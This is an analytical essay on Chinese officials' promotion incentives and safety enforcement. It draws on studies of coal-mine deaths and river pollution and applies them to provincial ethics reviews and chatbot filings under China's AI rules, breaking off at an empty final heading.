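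The result has not held up well. Su and Tao report that a 2010 study, which they both worked on, could not reproduce it after correcting errors in the data. The economist Michael Wiebe, who did not work on that study, also found no significant link between growth and promotion for provincial leaders in the same years. The Party tried out annual scoring on county leaders in 1988 and extended provisional rules to all leading officials only in 1998, three years after Li and Zhou's data end. The scorecard cannot explain promotions made before it was introduced, though superiors can reward growth without one.

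Wiebe also looked at prefecture-level cities, which rank between provinces and counties. *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (Wiebe, 2021) found no correlation between a city's growth and its leaders' promotion. Other researchers had reported one, so Wiebe re-examined the main studies and concluded that their results came from data errors or disappeared under reasonable changes to the model. Pang and colleagues caution that Wiebe did not have the original data, so these are replications only in a loose sense.

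In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) examined rank within the Central Committee, the Party's elite body of a few hundred members. They built a database of members' biographies and a method for estimating what goes with a higher rank when outsiders can see only part of the ranking. Strong growth did not bring a higher rank at any of the Party congresses they studied since the start of reform, but factional ties with top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected did.

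The revenue finding still implies some reward for growth, since a leader whose rank depends on revenue gains from local business. Wiebe mentions that local governments may have pursued growth to replace revenue that a 1994 tax reform shifted to the central government, rather than to win a tournament. Whether officials seek growth or revenue affects which companies they would want to protect. A large, profitable internet company helps with both, but a loss-making AI start-up adds to investment figures long before it pays much tax.

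Simple comparisons between officials can mislead both camps, because a talented or ambitious official may produce growth, make powerful friends and win promotion without any of these causing the others. Su and Tao therefore compare each provincial official with the same official at other times, using data from 1978 to 2020. When a new top leader takes over, an official who once worked closely with that person gains a patron without any change in talent. Promotion chances rose with such ties but not with growth, in both fast-growing and slow-growing periods. Since the data revealed an effect of ties, it is harder to blame the missing growth effect on too few cases.

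### County heads and governors

Landry, Lü and Duan's *Does Performance Matter?* (2018) suggests a way to reconcile these results. Rulers want capable subordinates but fear that they could become rivals. A county head doesn't threaten anyone in Beijing, so the Party can reward results at that level, but it needs to be surer of a provincial leader's loyalty. Landry and colleagues tested this on Party secretaries, the top officials in their areas, and on heads of government who took office between 1999 and 2007. Growth mattered more for promotion at lower levels, even after they allowed for political connections.

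Pang and colleagues summarise ten studies, some of which tested several levels. Counted by level, the results fit this explanation:

| Level | Number of studies | Studies with a significant link between growth and promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee | 1 | 0 |
| Provinces | 6 | 2 |
| Prefecture-level cities | 5 | 1 |
| Counties | 2 | 2 |

This count is crude, because a study with few promotions can miss a real effect. China has about thirty provinces but more than two thousand counties, so a weak link is easier to detect at the county level. The two county results also cover the same years, 1999 to 2007, so they may amount to a single finding.

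*Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, by Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, is one of the provincial studies without a significant link, but it reports a positive correlation between growth and promotion from 1993 to 2009. The correlation was stronger for leaders who had worked with top politicians. If growth helps mainly those who already have a patron, a study that averages over all leaders may find little effect. Su and Tao are sceptical that growth and connections work together in this way. They argue that capable officials attract offers from several patrons and so are less loyal to any one of them, which gives an autocrat a reason to avoid them.

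The link may also have changed over time. *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?*, which covers 1,422 mayors in 284 cities, found that good performance helped a mayor rise to Party secretary before 2006, when a new five-year plan began, but not afterwards. Connections with top leaders also helped.

If Landry and colleagues are right, promotion for growth is a bigger problem among the county officials who supervise mines and factories than in the provinces, which handle AI ethics reviews. But these studies cover Party secretaries, governors, mayors and county heads, not the heads of the provincial departments that organise the reviews. A department head's career depends on the province's leaders, so any pressure for growth depends on what those leaders ask for.

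### Acting on a belief

Officials may pursue growth even if it does little for their careers, as long as they believe that it helps. How they enforce safety rules therefore depends on what they believe about promotion rather than on how promotions are actually decided.

Growth targets seem to change officials' behaviour. In Kefan Chen's data on more than 1,600 city Party secretaries, growth figures just above the target were 1.5 to 2 times as common as one would expect without pressure to meet it. Some of this could be false reporting. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that officials there had inflated revenue and GDP by more than 20% between 2011 and 2014. But factories in cities that only just met their targets also used more energy and emitted more pollution, and Kefan Chen estimates that over 80% of the increase at these firms was real activity.

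The same working paper finds that each additional point of growth relative to the target raises the probability of promotion by 9–10%. This conflicts with Wiebe's result for cities, possibly because Chen compares growth with the target, while Wiebe looked at growth itself. By Chen's measure, a mayor who beats a 7% target with 8% growth has done better than one who misses an 11% target with 9% growth.

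*More but not better* (Cui and Li, 2024) comes closest to comparing officials who can still rise with officials who probably cannot. Cui and Li used age and rank at the start of the term to predict the promotion chances of 747 city Party secretaries. Under a leader with good prospects (at the 90th percentile), the entry rate of new manufacturing firms was about 4 percentage points higher than under one with poor prospects (at the 10th percentile), a difference of more than a fifth of the average rate. The new firms got easier access to land and capital, but they survived almost five months less. Cui and Li tested and rejected corruption as an explanation for the weak firms, and found that the firms were a poor match for the city's strengths. Since officials with good prospects are younger, energy or experience might explain part of the difference. The effect on firm entry also became weaker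 after 2008.

Pang and colleagues found that promotion incentives had no significant effect on how much prefecture-level cities budgeted or borrowed for development from 2000 to 2015. They measured these incentives by the number of higher posts open to city leaders and by each leader's own chances of promotion. Drawing partly on fieldwork, they argue that officials have other routes to promotion, such as personal ties, displays of loyalty and bribes, and that an official close to the age limit may prefer a quicker route.

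Both results can be true if ambitious officials rely on favours that hardly show up in a budget, such as permits, access to land and lenient inspections. But neither study measured inspections, and an official who hands out land generously may still be strict about safety.

Superiors may also reward good reports rather than good results. *The Limits of Meritocracy* shows that mayors who reported better enforcement of the one-child policy were more likely to be promoted, while a measure they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The paper argues that the government wanted to promote able officials but underestimated how hard their reports were to verify. Reports on AI reviews would be at least as hard to verify, because births eventually show up in a census, while a careless review may never be discovered.

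### New goals and the 2026 campaign

Much of this evidence comes from the years before Xi Jinping took power in 2012. *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* (Wang 2018) argues that the ranking of hard, soft and veto targets no longer describes what the system contains or how officials behave. Some of the change began before Xi. Stability and environmental protection were already on scorecards in 2006, and national rules from 2006 and 2009 added growth per head, though total growth and revenue stayed prominent. Local growth targets became less ambitious after 2013, which is consistent with other research that found less emphasis on the economy in evaluations.

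Officials interviewed for The Diplomat's article went further and said growth was no longer a priority. Superiors now evaluate each office as a whole, so if the investment office misses its target, its head is held responsible and the staff lose nothing. Local governments have abolished performance bonuses. Inspectors check every step of a policy as well as its outcome. One official gave the example of a township that helped farmers raise pigs. It once had to show only that each family had pigs, but now it also has to produce the bidding documents and photographs of the handover. Many officials said that perfect paperwork now mattered more than the task itself.

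In such a system, AI enforcement is more likely to fail because officials complete the paperwork for a review without taking it seriously than because they do an investor a favour. But the article mainly describes the incentives of local government office staff, and a city's Party secretary may have different ones. The article also reports that tax bureaus now investigate the tax breaks and subsidies that local governments used to offer investors, which makes lenient enforcement a more tempting substitute.

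Not every province has turned away from growth. In 2023 Gansu's organisation department was planning special assessments of leaders in fourteen cities, focused on their ability to attract investment. An AI data centre would presumably count in a leader's favour even if the rules never mentioned AI.

In late February 2026 the Party began a five-month campaign to teach officials a "correct" understanding of performance. Frank Chen (2026), in *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets*, reports that it particularly targeted local leaders such as governors and mayors. The Party's General Office told them in a notice to follow Xi's directives on high-quality development and do work that benefits the people. The campaign singled out debt, fraud and vanity projects. The discipline notice about the Party secretary who left Zibo in debt appeared in April, during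 the campaign.

Formally, the launch changed what officials had to study and prioritize, but not the formula by which superiors judge growth. *China's pivot from GDP obsession sparks cadre confusion, testing local governance* (Frank Chen, 2026) quotes Tang Dajie, a researcher at the China Enterprise Institute, as saying that Beijing had not explained how it would overhaul its appraisal of economic growth. Officials in Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang passed the directives down at their first meetings after the New Year holiday. Many provincial leaders responded cautiously by repeating central slogans, pointing to improvements in the business environment and putting more effort into technological innovation.

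This kind of caution benefits AI companies. A leader who can no longer boast about a new steelworks can present an AI laboratory as high-quality development, so courting one satisfies both the old growth measure and the new campaign.

AI safety has no such natural place among the goals. A leader might lose points for social stability if an AI accident caused public anger, but would gain none for a careful review that prevented the accident, because there would be nothing to score. The industry ministry promised to reward regions that did well in its ethics-review pilot, but it does not decide who becomes a governor.

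## What happened when such officials enforced mine-safety and pollution rules?

China's central government has changed who supervised an industry, or what it rewarded the supervisors for, several times, and economists have compared deaths and pollution before and after these changes. None of these studies is about AI, but they are the best evidence on whether officials' incentives cause lax enforcement. In several of the comparisons, officials' incentives changed while the law stayed the same, which helps distinguish officials who are unwilling to enforce the rules from those who lack the staff or powers to do so.

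### Local ties in the coal mines

In March 1998 Beijing handed the country's 94 large state coal mines, which were losing money, to the provinces. The provinces took over management, tax revenue and safety supervision. In February 2001 a new central agency took over safety supervision, but the provinces continued to run the mines. Jia and Nie used these changes to test their model of collusion. Using data for 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005, they compared death rates during the three years of provincial supervision with those in the years before and after.

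Over the whole period, about 2.5 miners died per million tons of coal. The rate was 1.0 to 1.3 deaths higher under provincial supervision, or roughly half the average. This comparison is weak on its own because the reform reached every province at the same time, so other changes at state mines in those years, such as managers cutting maintenance to stem losses, would look the same in the data. The provinces may also have lacked inspectors. The rise in deaths after 1998 is clearer than the fall after 2001, which is within the margin of error.

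Jia and Nie also compared provinces by whether the vice governor in charge of industrial safety was a native. They traced the careers of all 71 people who held the job, about 43% of whom served in the province where they were born. Natives have usually known local managers for longer, which makes it easier to build the trust that an illegal bargain needs. Under provincial supervision, provinces with a native vice governor had about 4 more deaths per million tons than the others, a gap larger than the average death rate in those years. Before 1998, there was no significant difference between the two groups. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the gap, because provinces with native vice governors had no obvious reason to have fewer inspectors or less money than the rest.

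The two results together suggest that provincial supervision alone did little harm. An extra 4 deaths in 43% of provinces would raise the average by about 1.7, which is more than the total increase that Jia and Nie found. Provinces with an outsider in charge also gained tax revenue from the reform, but their mines seem to have become hardly more dangerous. On these figures, the reward for growth led to more deaths only where the official in charge had local ties.

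The main reason to doubt this conclusion is the small number of provinces. Zhejiang had an exceptionally high death rate in 1998 under a native vice governor. Without that observation, the gap shrinks to between 2.0 and 3.6 deaths, depending on the year. With a stricter calculation of the margin of error, the main result is only borderline significant. Dangerous provinces might also have been more likely to get a native vice governor, but Jia and Nie found no sign of this, and the result held when they followed the same vice governors over time. Natives may have found it easier to hide deaths, in which case the true gap was larger.

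Jia and Nie's evidence on the press is much weaker. They measured exposure by the number of newspapers published per 1,000 people. A typical difference between provinces (one standard deviation) was associated with about 3 fewer deaths per million tons. That is implausibly large when the average is 2.5, and the estimate is no longer statistically significant once each province is allowed its own trend. Jia and Nie called the finding very preliminary and left newspapers out of the abstract of their published article.

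In an earlier Chinese article on the same mines, *政企合谋与矿难*, Nie and Jiang (2011) treated collusion as more likely when the vice governor was a native of the province, was in the fifth year of a term, or was over 50 on taking the post. These conditions were associated with more deaths between 1998 and 2002, but not before 1998 or after 2003, when the central safety agencies gained independence from local governments and from coal production. The data largely overlap with Jia and Nie's, so the results provide little independent confirmation.

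Data on individual companies provide better support. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones. The same company also had a higher death rate when it was connected than when it was not. Inspectors reported fewer safety violations at connected companies until somebody died. Overwork alone would not explain this, because overworked inspectors would also have missed violations at unconnected companies. Companies might acquire connections while expanding quickly, which is itself dangerous, but that would not explain why inspectors reported fewer violations.

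### Dirty water at the provincial border

Researchers can compare pollution at different points along a river within one province, where the leaders and their reward for growth are the same and only the people harmed differ. Pollution released mid-province harms the province's own residents, but near the downstream border it mostly harms the neighbours. If officials enforce the rules less strictly when others bear the harm, the water should be dirtier at the border.

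*Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2013) uses readings from 499 monitoring stations between 2004 and 2010. The central government ran the stations, so provinces could not easily alter the figures. The main measure was chemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the pollution in a water sample. Before 2006, stations on provincial borders averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre, about 70% more than stations inside provinces, according to the American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015), a summary of the paper's published version.

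From 2006, China's new five-year plan made chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of organic water pollution, a veto target for provincial leaders. Missing a veto target could cancel out a leader's other achievements in their evaluation. The central government also held upstream provinces responsible for the water they passed on and invited downstream provinces to complain. COD then fell across the country, and by about 2 milligrams per litre more at provincial borders than elsewhere.

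Part of that difference arises because border stations started with higher readings, so the same percentage fall is a larger fall in milligrams. In the working paper, readings fell between 2004 and 2010 by about 2.9 milligrams at interior stations and about 7.0 at border stations. Measured against the starting levels in the published version, those are falls of very roughly 40% and 55%. Border stations did improve faster, but the difference is less dramatic in percentage terms.

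The pollutants that Beijing did not count when evaluating officials are the best control group. Petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol are more harmful to health than COD, but none of them fell faster at the borders. Dissolved oxygen rose there, which Kahn and colleagues took as a sign of worse pollution. But cleaner rivers normally hold more oxygen, so the rise was probably a side effect of the lower COD. The laws on mercury had not weakened, and the provinces had not lost their inspectors. Leaders worked on the pollutant that could keep them from being promoted, which is the multitask problem applied to pollution that crosses borders.

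They did so partly by moving the pollution. Paper mills produced about 2.5% of the country's industrial output but nearly a third of its industrial COD. Provinces control industrial zoning, and mills that opened after 2005 were farther from the border stations than older ones. Kahn and colleagues found no such shift around stations inside provinces. Moving the mills still helps people downstream, but it doesn't make the mills cleaner.

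The study has two main weaknesses. It has only two years of readings from before the plan, and the border gap may already have been narrowing in the second, although that estimate is imprecise. Beijing also introduced the promotion rule together with the right to complain, so nobody can say how much each contributed. COD at the borders fell faster where leaders were younger, which suggests that the promotion rule mattered. But the working paper found this for Party secretaries and not for governors, while the American Economic Association attributes it to governors.

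An earlier campaign hardly improved water quality. According to *Polluting thy neighbor*, a 2015 article on river pollution, the State Council ordered a 10% cut in discharges in 2001, to be met by 2005. It gave each province a target and counted the result in its officials' evaluations. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same research, which found about 30% more water-polluting production in the last county before a provincial border than elsewhere. A province can meet a target for its total discharges and still let polluters cluster where the river flows into the next province.

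Local enforcement can also weaken without China's system of promotion. When some US states took over enforcement of the Clean Water Act from the federal government, water quality downstream of them fell by about 4%, according to a 2005 study by the economist Hilary Sigman. Governors are chosen by voters rather than superiors, but the people downstream vote in another state, so a governor has less reason to protect their water.

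### Ambitious leaders and the accidents nobody notices

The studies of mines and rivers provide little evidence about the effect of ambition itself. The most direct test compares leaders who can still be promoted with leaders who cannot. *GDP or Life?*, a working paper by Hu and Hao Yang, makes this comparison in Chinese cities, whose leaders are no longer eligible for promotion after the age of 57. Deaths in workplace accidents fell by 19.3% once a city's leader reached 58.

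The decline came almost entirely from smaller accidents. The number of major accidents hardly changed when leaders turned 58. Major accidents attract reporters and national investigators and can end a career, so even ambitious leaders had reason to prevent them. Hu and Yang trace the extra deaths to laxer safety regulation in the less hazardous industries. They found no evidence that a larger economy or a different mix of industries was responsible. Governments also gave workplace safety more attention in their annual reports after the leader's prospects had ended. This closely fits the multitask problem, because the neglect was worst where superiors were least likely to notice.

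A leader of 58 also differs from one of 55 in experience and perhaps in temperament, but such differences build up gradually and would not normally produce a change at one particular birthday. False reporting probably works against the finding, since a leader with no prospect of promotion has less reason to hide deaths, which should raise the recorded number. The result requires only that city leaders believe growth wins promotion, whether or not it does. Incentives have since changed. SCCEI's *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials* explains that from 2018 a major accident automatically disqualified officials from promotion, though that rule does not address small accidents.

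In *Pollution for promotion* (2025), Ruixue Jia, who also co-wrote the coal study, examines what happens when a provincial governor gains a connection to the top leadership. A governor counts as connected if a former colleague sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of leaders who decide on provincial promotions. The committee's membership changed in 1997, 2002 and 2007, so a governor could gain or lose a connection through no action of their own. Jia argues that a connection makes good growth figures more valuable to a governor, because the two together win promotion.

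In the 2013 draft of *Pollution for Promotion*, which covers 30 provinces from 1993 to 2010, a governor gaining a connection raised industrial COD by about 12%. Sulphur dioxide rose by about 8%, but that estimate was too imprecise to be strong evidence. COD per unit of output rose by about 9%, so higher output alone does not explain the increase in COD. Jia also found that during droughts, which make hydropower scarce, provinces burned about 4% more coal for electricity, or about 9% more if the governor was connected. The published version adds satellite measurements, which a province cannot falsify.

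This evidence is weaker than the result for city leaders. Only 47 of the 474 yearly observations come from governors whose connections changed. Connections may also raise pollution because a patron protects a governor from punishment or sends money from Beijing. Jia found no sign of protection and concluded that money could not explain everything. But the argument still depends on growth and connections reinforcing each other, which Su and Tao doubt. Jia also did not observe enforcement. A governor can approve a coal-fired power station that breaks no rule, so some of the extra pollution may come from weak rules or from legal choices about what to build.

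Older officials may neglect safety less but collude more. City leaders presided over fewer deaths once they were too old for promotion, yet Nie and Jiang treat an older vice governor as a sign of collusion and recommend appointing younger ones. Both can be right, because an official with no prospects has less reason to sacrifice safety for growth but also less to lose by taking a bribe. Jia makes a similar point in the 2013 draft, that corruption matters more for politicians with little hope of rising, such as those in charge of a single sector. Taking away the growth reward might therefore reduce neglect but leave collusion unchanged or worsen it.

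### How far the comparison with AI holds

In October 2010, a gas explosion killed 32 miners in Henan province. Gas levels had passed the legal limit 22 hours earlier, and managers had ignored the warning. Officials neglected mine safety even though the harm was local, came within a day, and was easy to count. The harm from a careless AI safety assessment has few of these features.

The studies support the worry that enforcement will suffer because AI safety is hard to measure. Ambitious city leaders kept preventing the accidents their superiors would notice, and provinces cleaned up the pollutant their superiors evaluated them on. Beijing could add mercury to those evaluations whenever it chose, and it set mercury targets in 2011, but it cannot evaluate officials on flaws in an AI model that reviewers missed. This tends to make enforcement weaker for AI than for mines, except where failures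 leave a visible record, as driverless car crashes do.

Officials also have less reason to prevent harms that appear after they leave office. The vice governors in charge of mine safety stayed in office for about four years on average, which was long enough to be held responsible for most of the explosions they had made more likely, but would be too short for an AI flaw that takes five years to cause harm. A researcher who repeated Jia and Nie's comparison for AI after three years might find no deaths in either the strict or the lax provinces and wrongly conclude that strictness made no difference.

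Most of the harm from AI may also fall outside the province, so river pollution is a better guide than mine accidents. Even river pollution probably understates the problem, because water crosses the border at a known place where Beijing has a monitoring station, and the province downstream knows whom to blame. Someone defrauded by a chatbot in Sichuan is unlikely to know that a department in Zhejiang organised the review, so no neighbouring government has an obvious complaint to make.

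Beijing watches the few large AI companies closely, which should make hidden bargains riskier but gives only limited protection. The 94 mines in the coal study were also few and large, and a ministry in Beijing had run them until 1998, yet deaths rose when the provinces took over. Attention from Beijing helps only if it is directed at safety. If Beijing mainly wants a company to catch up with foreign competitors, a lenient province serves that goal.

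Unlike mines, AI companies can also move, and the evidence from mines cannot show how much that matters. The evidence from paper mills is a little more relevant, but it shows provinces steering new plants within their own borders, not competing with each other for them. A Chinese AI company could in principle get different reviewers for its second ethics review by registering in another province. Companies' ability to move pushes towards leniency, but the size of this effect can't be estimated from any of these studies.

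Officials have less to gain from skipping an AI review than they had from ignoring a gas alarm in a mine, unless the company is racing to launch or the reviewers demand expensive changes. A mine that stops work because of gas loses that day's coal, and the province loses the tax on it. China's expert reviewers have 30 days to finish a review, and delaying a new product by a month costs a province little revenue.

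The influence of local ties may carry over most directly to AI. An official who helped an AI company find land, electricity and funding will know its managers about as well as a native vice governor knew the managers of the mines. In the coal study, such familiarity mattered more than the transfer of power to the provinces. If the same holds for AI, the main concern is provinces where the people who recruited the companies also choose the experts who review them.

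## Who enforces China's AI rules, and how strictly?

A Chinese province has more influence over a risky AI research project than over a chatbot. A company applies to offer a chatbot through its local internet regulator, but the national regulator in Beijing completes the procedure. For most high-risk research projects, a department of the provincial government organises the expert review, and the rules require no further check by a ministry. A province that wants to please a company can therefore do so most easily through the research procedure, which dates only from April 2026 and has hardly any record yet.

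### Filing a chatbot

A company in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, that wants to open a language model to the public first needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. These requirements have applied to generative AI since August 2023. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang called this a licence and wrote in 2024 that no other country required one before launch. The company applies through its local internet regulator and completes the filing with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

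A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through an easier process. If the app only calls the model through an API, the local regulator registers it. Once live, the app must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, so anyone can check whether it has one.

The CAC (国家网信办) publishes running totals of generative AI services that have completed filing, most recently in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. Yicai (第一财经) reported the previous two updates in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

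| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings have grown steadily, by 120 to 133 every two months since May. Local registrations have sped up, from 68 in May and June to 133 in July and August and 224 in September and October. Building an app on an existing model is cheap, so there may be more apps. Local regulators may have pursued unregistered apps or made registration easier. It is unclear from the totals which explanation is right, because they count only successful applications.

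Beijing's city government presents filing partly as a service to companies. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), officials told a press conference in February that the city had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in the country. They credited one-on-one guidance for applicants with cutting the average filing time to two months. This may be harmless, since a well-prepared application saves everyone time and the CAC still has to accept it. If city officials were passing careless assessments, the CAC would presumably send more of them back, so rejection rates for each province would help show whether Beijing's speed comes from better applications or easier checks.

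A local regulator could not protect an unfiled chatbot for long if it became popular. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says that app stores must verify compliance before they list a service, and that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or illegal content. AI companions, which imitate a human personality, need a CAC security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. A large user base therefore attracts Beijing's attention, whereas an official rewarded for growth would want to spare the largest companies.

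### Reviewing a research project

Now suppose the Hangzhou company starts to develop software that runs a chemical plant with little human supervision. The software doesn't sway public opinion, so the company does not need to file it as a chatbot. But it does fall under the April 2026 ethics measures, whose list of high-risk work has three entries:

- systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
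- models and apps that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The company's own ethics committee reviews the project first. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend the meeting. It has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. The company then applies to the province for the second review, which takes up to another 30 days. If the project goes ahead, the committee generally has to check it again at least every six months. Some companies have set up such committees recently, including the social platform Soul App, which announced one in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026).

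A company without a suitable committee can hire a service centre instead. Local authorities may set up these centres with help from existing institutions, and either the authorities or the relevant ministries supervise them. 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, says the new services aim partly to reduce companies' compliance costs, with extra help for small firms. That is sensible, because a start-up with twelve employees can hardly afford its own lawyer and ethicist. But the aim of cutting costs also gives the centres a reason to work quickly.

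The province can also delegate the second review to a service centre. The measures, in Geopolitechs' translation, forbid one centre to carry out both reviews of the same project. They do not forbid a centre to review an application it advised on, or a province to use two of its own centres. The Hangzhou company could hire one centre for the first review, and the province could give the second to another centre under the same local supervision. The first centre would then make the final decision. Although formally separate from the company, neither centre would be independent of the local government, which wants the company to succeed.

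Much therefore depends on which department a province puts in charge. The measures leave the choice to the provincial government and do not exclude departments that promote the AI industry, as the obvious candidates do. The industry ministry leads the national work on AI ethics, and its provincial counterparts support local manufacturers and software companies. The science ministry coordinates research ethics in general, and its provincial counterparts fund research.

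Shanghai illustrates the possible conflict. In July 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization offered up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for work on technologies such as industrial AI models and agents. If the city also made the commission responsible for ethics reviews, the commission would organise reviews of projects it might be funding. However, its funding is not only for faster development, since it also offered up to 10 million yuan for security products that protect industrial models and agents. A health or market-regulation department would have less to gain from the projects, but it would probably also have less technical knowledge and so might be less able to review them.

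### When the filing replaces the review

The second entry on the high-risk list covers almost the same services as the filing rules. The measures exempt projects whose filing already covers ethics, so provincial experts will probably never review most public chatbots. They will mainly review projects that affect people's health or physical safety, and perhaps models that companies develop but don't release publicly.

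For chatbots, the exemption reduces local influence because it leaves the decision with the CAC. It may also leave some risks unexamined. The ethics review covers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. China's earlier generative AI rules focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection and gave little guidance on ethics, according to *China's new AI rules*, an overview from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

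If filing hardly deals with ethics, an official who exempts a chatbot from expert review because it has a filing number is misapplying the rule. Geopolitechs reports that companies now have to submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, which may formally satisfy the exemption's condition. But the proof can come from the company's own committee, so the filing may not add the outside judgement that the expert review would have provided.

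The industry ministry's pilot programme should produce the first evidence on how the reviews work. Each participating province nominated one or two cities, and the ministry monitored their progress every month. In August the Beijing News reported that the ministry was organising the work in several cities. The pilot ended on 30 November, and the cities must now send the ministry summary reports. The minimum was only three expert reviews per province, which is too few to compare provinces. The reports would still be useful if they showed how often experts rejected a first review or demanded changes, and whether the companies involved received local subsidies.

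The ministry can also monitor the provinces through a national platform, where companies must enter their high-risk projects and report on them every year. Officials could use these records to find provinces that have many such projects and never object to any. But the ministry is also responsible for industrial growth, so it may not be much more eager to find problems than the provinces are.

### Paying companies to come

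Local governments treat AI companies mainly as sources of investment. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined policy documents, contracts and company records, and concluded that local authorities steer these companies more with money than with commands. The province of Guizhou attracts data centres with cheap land and hydropower. Shandong subsidises suppliers of humanoid robots. Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models and another 200 million for applying AI, about $96 million in total.

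In January, Beijing's city government set a goal of raising the output of the city's core AI industry above one trillion yuan within two years, according to 王 (2026), a reporter for China City News.

Subsidies can also make a penalty more expensive. 北京经开区's *2026年支持人工智能公共创新平台建设专项奖励办事指南* (2026), a guide from a Beijing development zone, offers up to 10 million yuan a year to organisations that build shared platforms for the AI industry. Applicants must have had no major administrative penalty in the past three years. If a company receives the maximum every year, a single major penalty could cost it 30 million yuan in subsidies on top of any fine. This gives the company a strong reason to follow the rules, but it also gives officials who want to keep funding the company a reason to classify a violation as minor.

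Cheng and Lim go further and argue that local governments apply rules selectively to attract important AI companies. They mention the internet company Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan and two drone cases. The delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 under a local pilot scheme, but received formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. In 2017, Shaanxi province let the online retailer JD.com test drone deliveries across the province, and a year later the national regulator chose the company to lead an official pilot there.

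The drone cases are weaker evidence of lax enforcement than they appear, because the rules themselves were weak. When Meituan started, China had no national regulation specific to such drones, and Shenzhen's own guidelines were vague. The city allowed an activity before the national government had decided how to regulate it. That may be risky, but it is not clear that Shenzhen disregarded a rule that a stricter city would have applied. Shaanxi's early permission raises the same problem. Cheng and Lim also acknowledge that local officials often lack technical skills, so even where a clear rule exists, leniency may not come from a desire for growth.

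Showing that competition for companies weakened enforcement would require comparing cities. For example, it would help to find two cities that had the same power to refuse a drone company, where only the city courting the company approved its application. Cheng and Lim describe prominent projects that went ahead, so we can learn little from their account about applications that cities turned down.

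They also cite a study of 6,541 yearly observations of Chinese companies between 2007 and 2018, which found that companies spent more on entertainment and donations when local leadership changed. This suggests that companies value good relations with new officials, and familiarity mattered a great deal in the coal mines. But the spending does not prove that officials later ignored safety violations, and the study was not specifically about AI companies.

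Companies also influence the rules before anybody enforces them. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, used his seat on China's top political advisory body to call for policies that would help driverless cars reach the market. SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, helped write technical standards for AI. A province that enforces strictly can do little to fix a national rule that companies have weakened.

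### Zhang's argument and what happened next

Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted AI laws in 2022, before China had national rules on generative AI. Four of the five substantive chapters in Shenzhen's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) are about research, infrastructure, uses for AI and industry support. The other is about governance, and calls for assessments of high-risk applications before they go into use. Shanghai's law provides for compliance reviews of listed high-risk products, but also allows departments to list minor violations that they will not punish.

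Zhang argued in 2024 that such local laws, and the national measures on generative AI, offered the Chinese public little protection. In Zhang's view, they were mainly meant to signal that the government supported the industry and to get companies, ministries and local authorities to work together. Investors needed the reassurance because a crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had frightened them. Zhang drew on a theory that laws can influence people by informing and coordinating them, even if nobody is punished for violations.

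This argument applies to the national government as much as to local ones. Zhang pointed out that the Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. The economy had been weak since early 2023, and American export controls on chips had made the government more eager to help domestic companies catch up. If Beijing wanted leniency, a lenient province was carrying out national policy, and the usual account of local officials sacrificing safety against Beijing's wishes would not apply.

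Beijing has added several protections since then. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* records that a mandatory national standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The ethics measures followed in April 2026, and rules on AI companions in July. The companion rules address emotional dependence and psychological harm, particularly among children and older people, so the national rules are no longer just a signal to investors.

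Enforcement has also increased, at least for content. Smart AI Trends (2026), an investment blog, reports that by mid-2025, platforms guided by Shanghai's internet regulator had removed more than 820,000 pieces of AI-generated content, closed over 1,400 accounts and disabled about 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules. By May 2026, the national regulator had expanded enforcement of labelling rules for AI content and short videos, according to Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026). ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly received a formal warning. Tech Jack Solutions, which relies on the state news agency Xinhua for the details, describes the warning as potentially the first action against a major platform under the labelling rules.

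These actions are evidence against a broad reading of Zhang's argument, in which China's AI rules exist mostly for show. They are weaker evidence about the local laws, because the labelling cases rest on national rules and Shanghai's removals came during a national campaign against the misuse of AI that the CAC had begun in April 2025. Neither shows a city using its own AI law to restrain a company it had recruited. Zhang also expected the government to care most about AI that threatened political control, and removing illegal posts and unlabelled deepfakes fits that expectation quite well.

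### Strict about content, perhaps less so about safety

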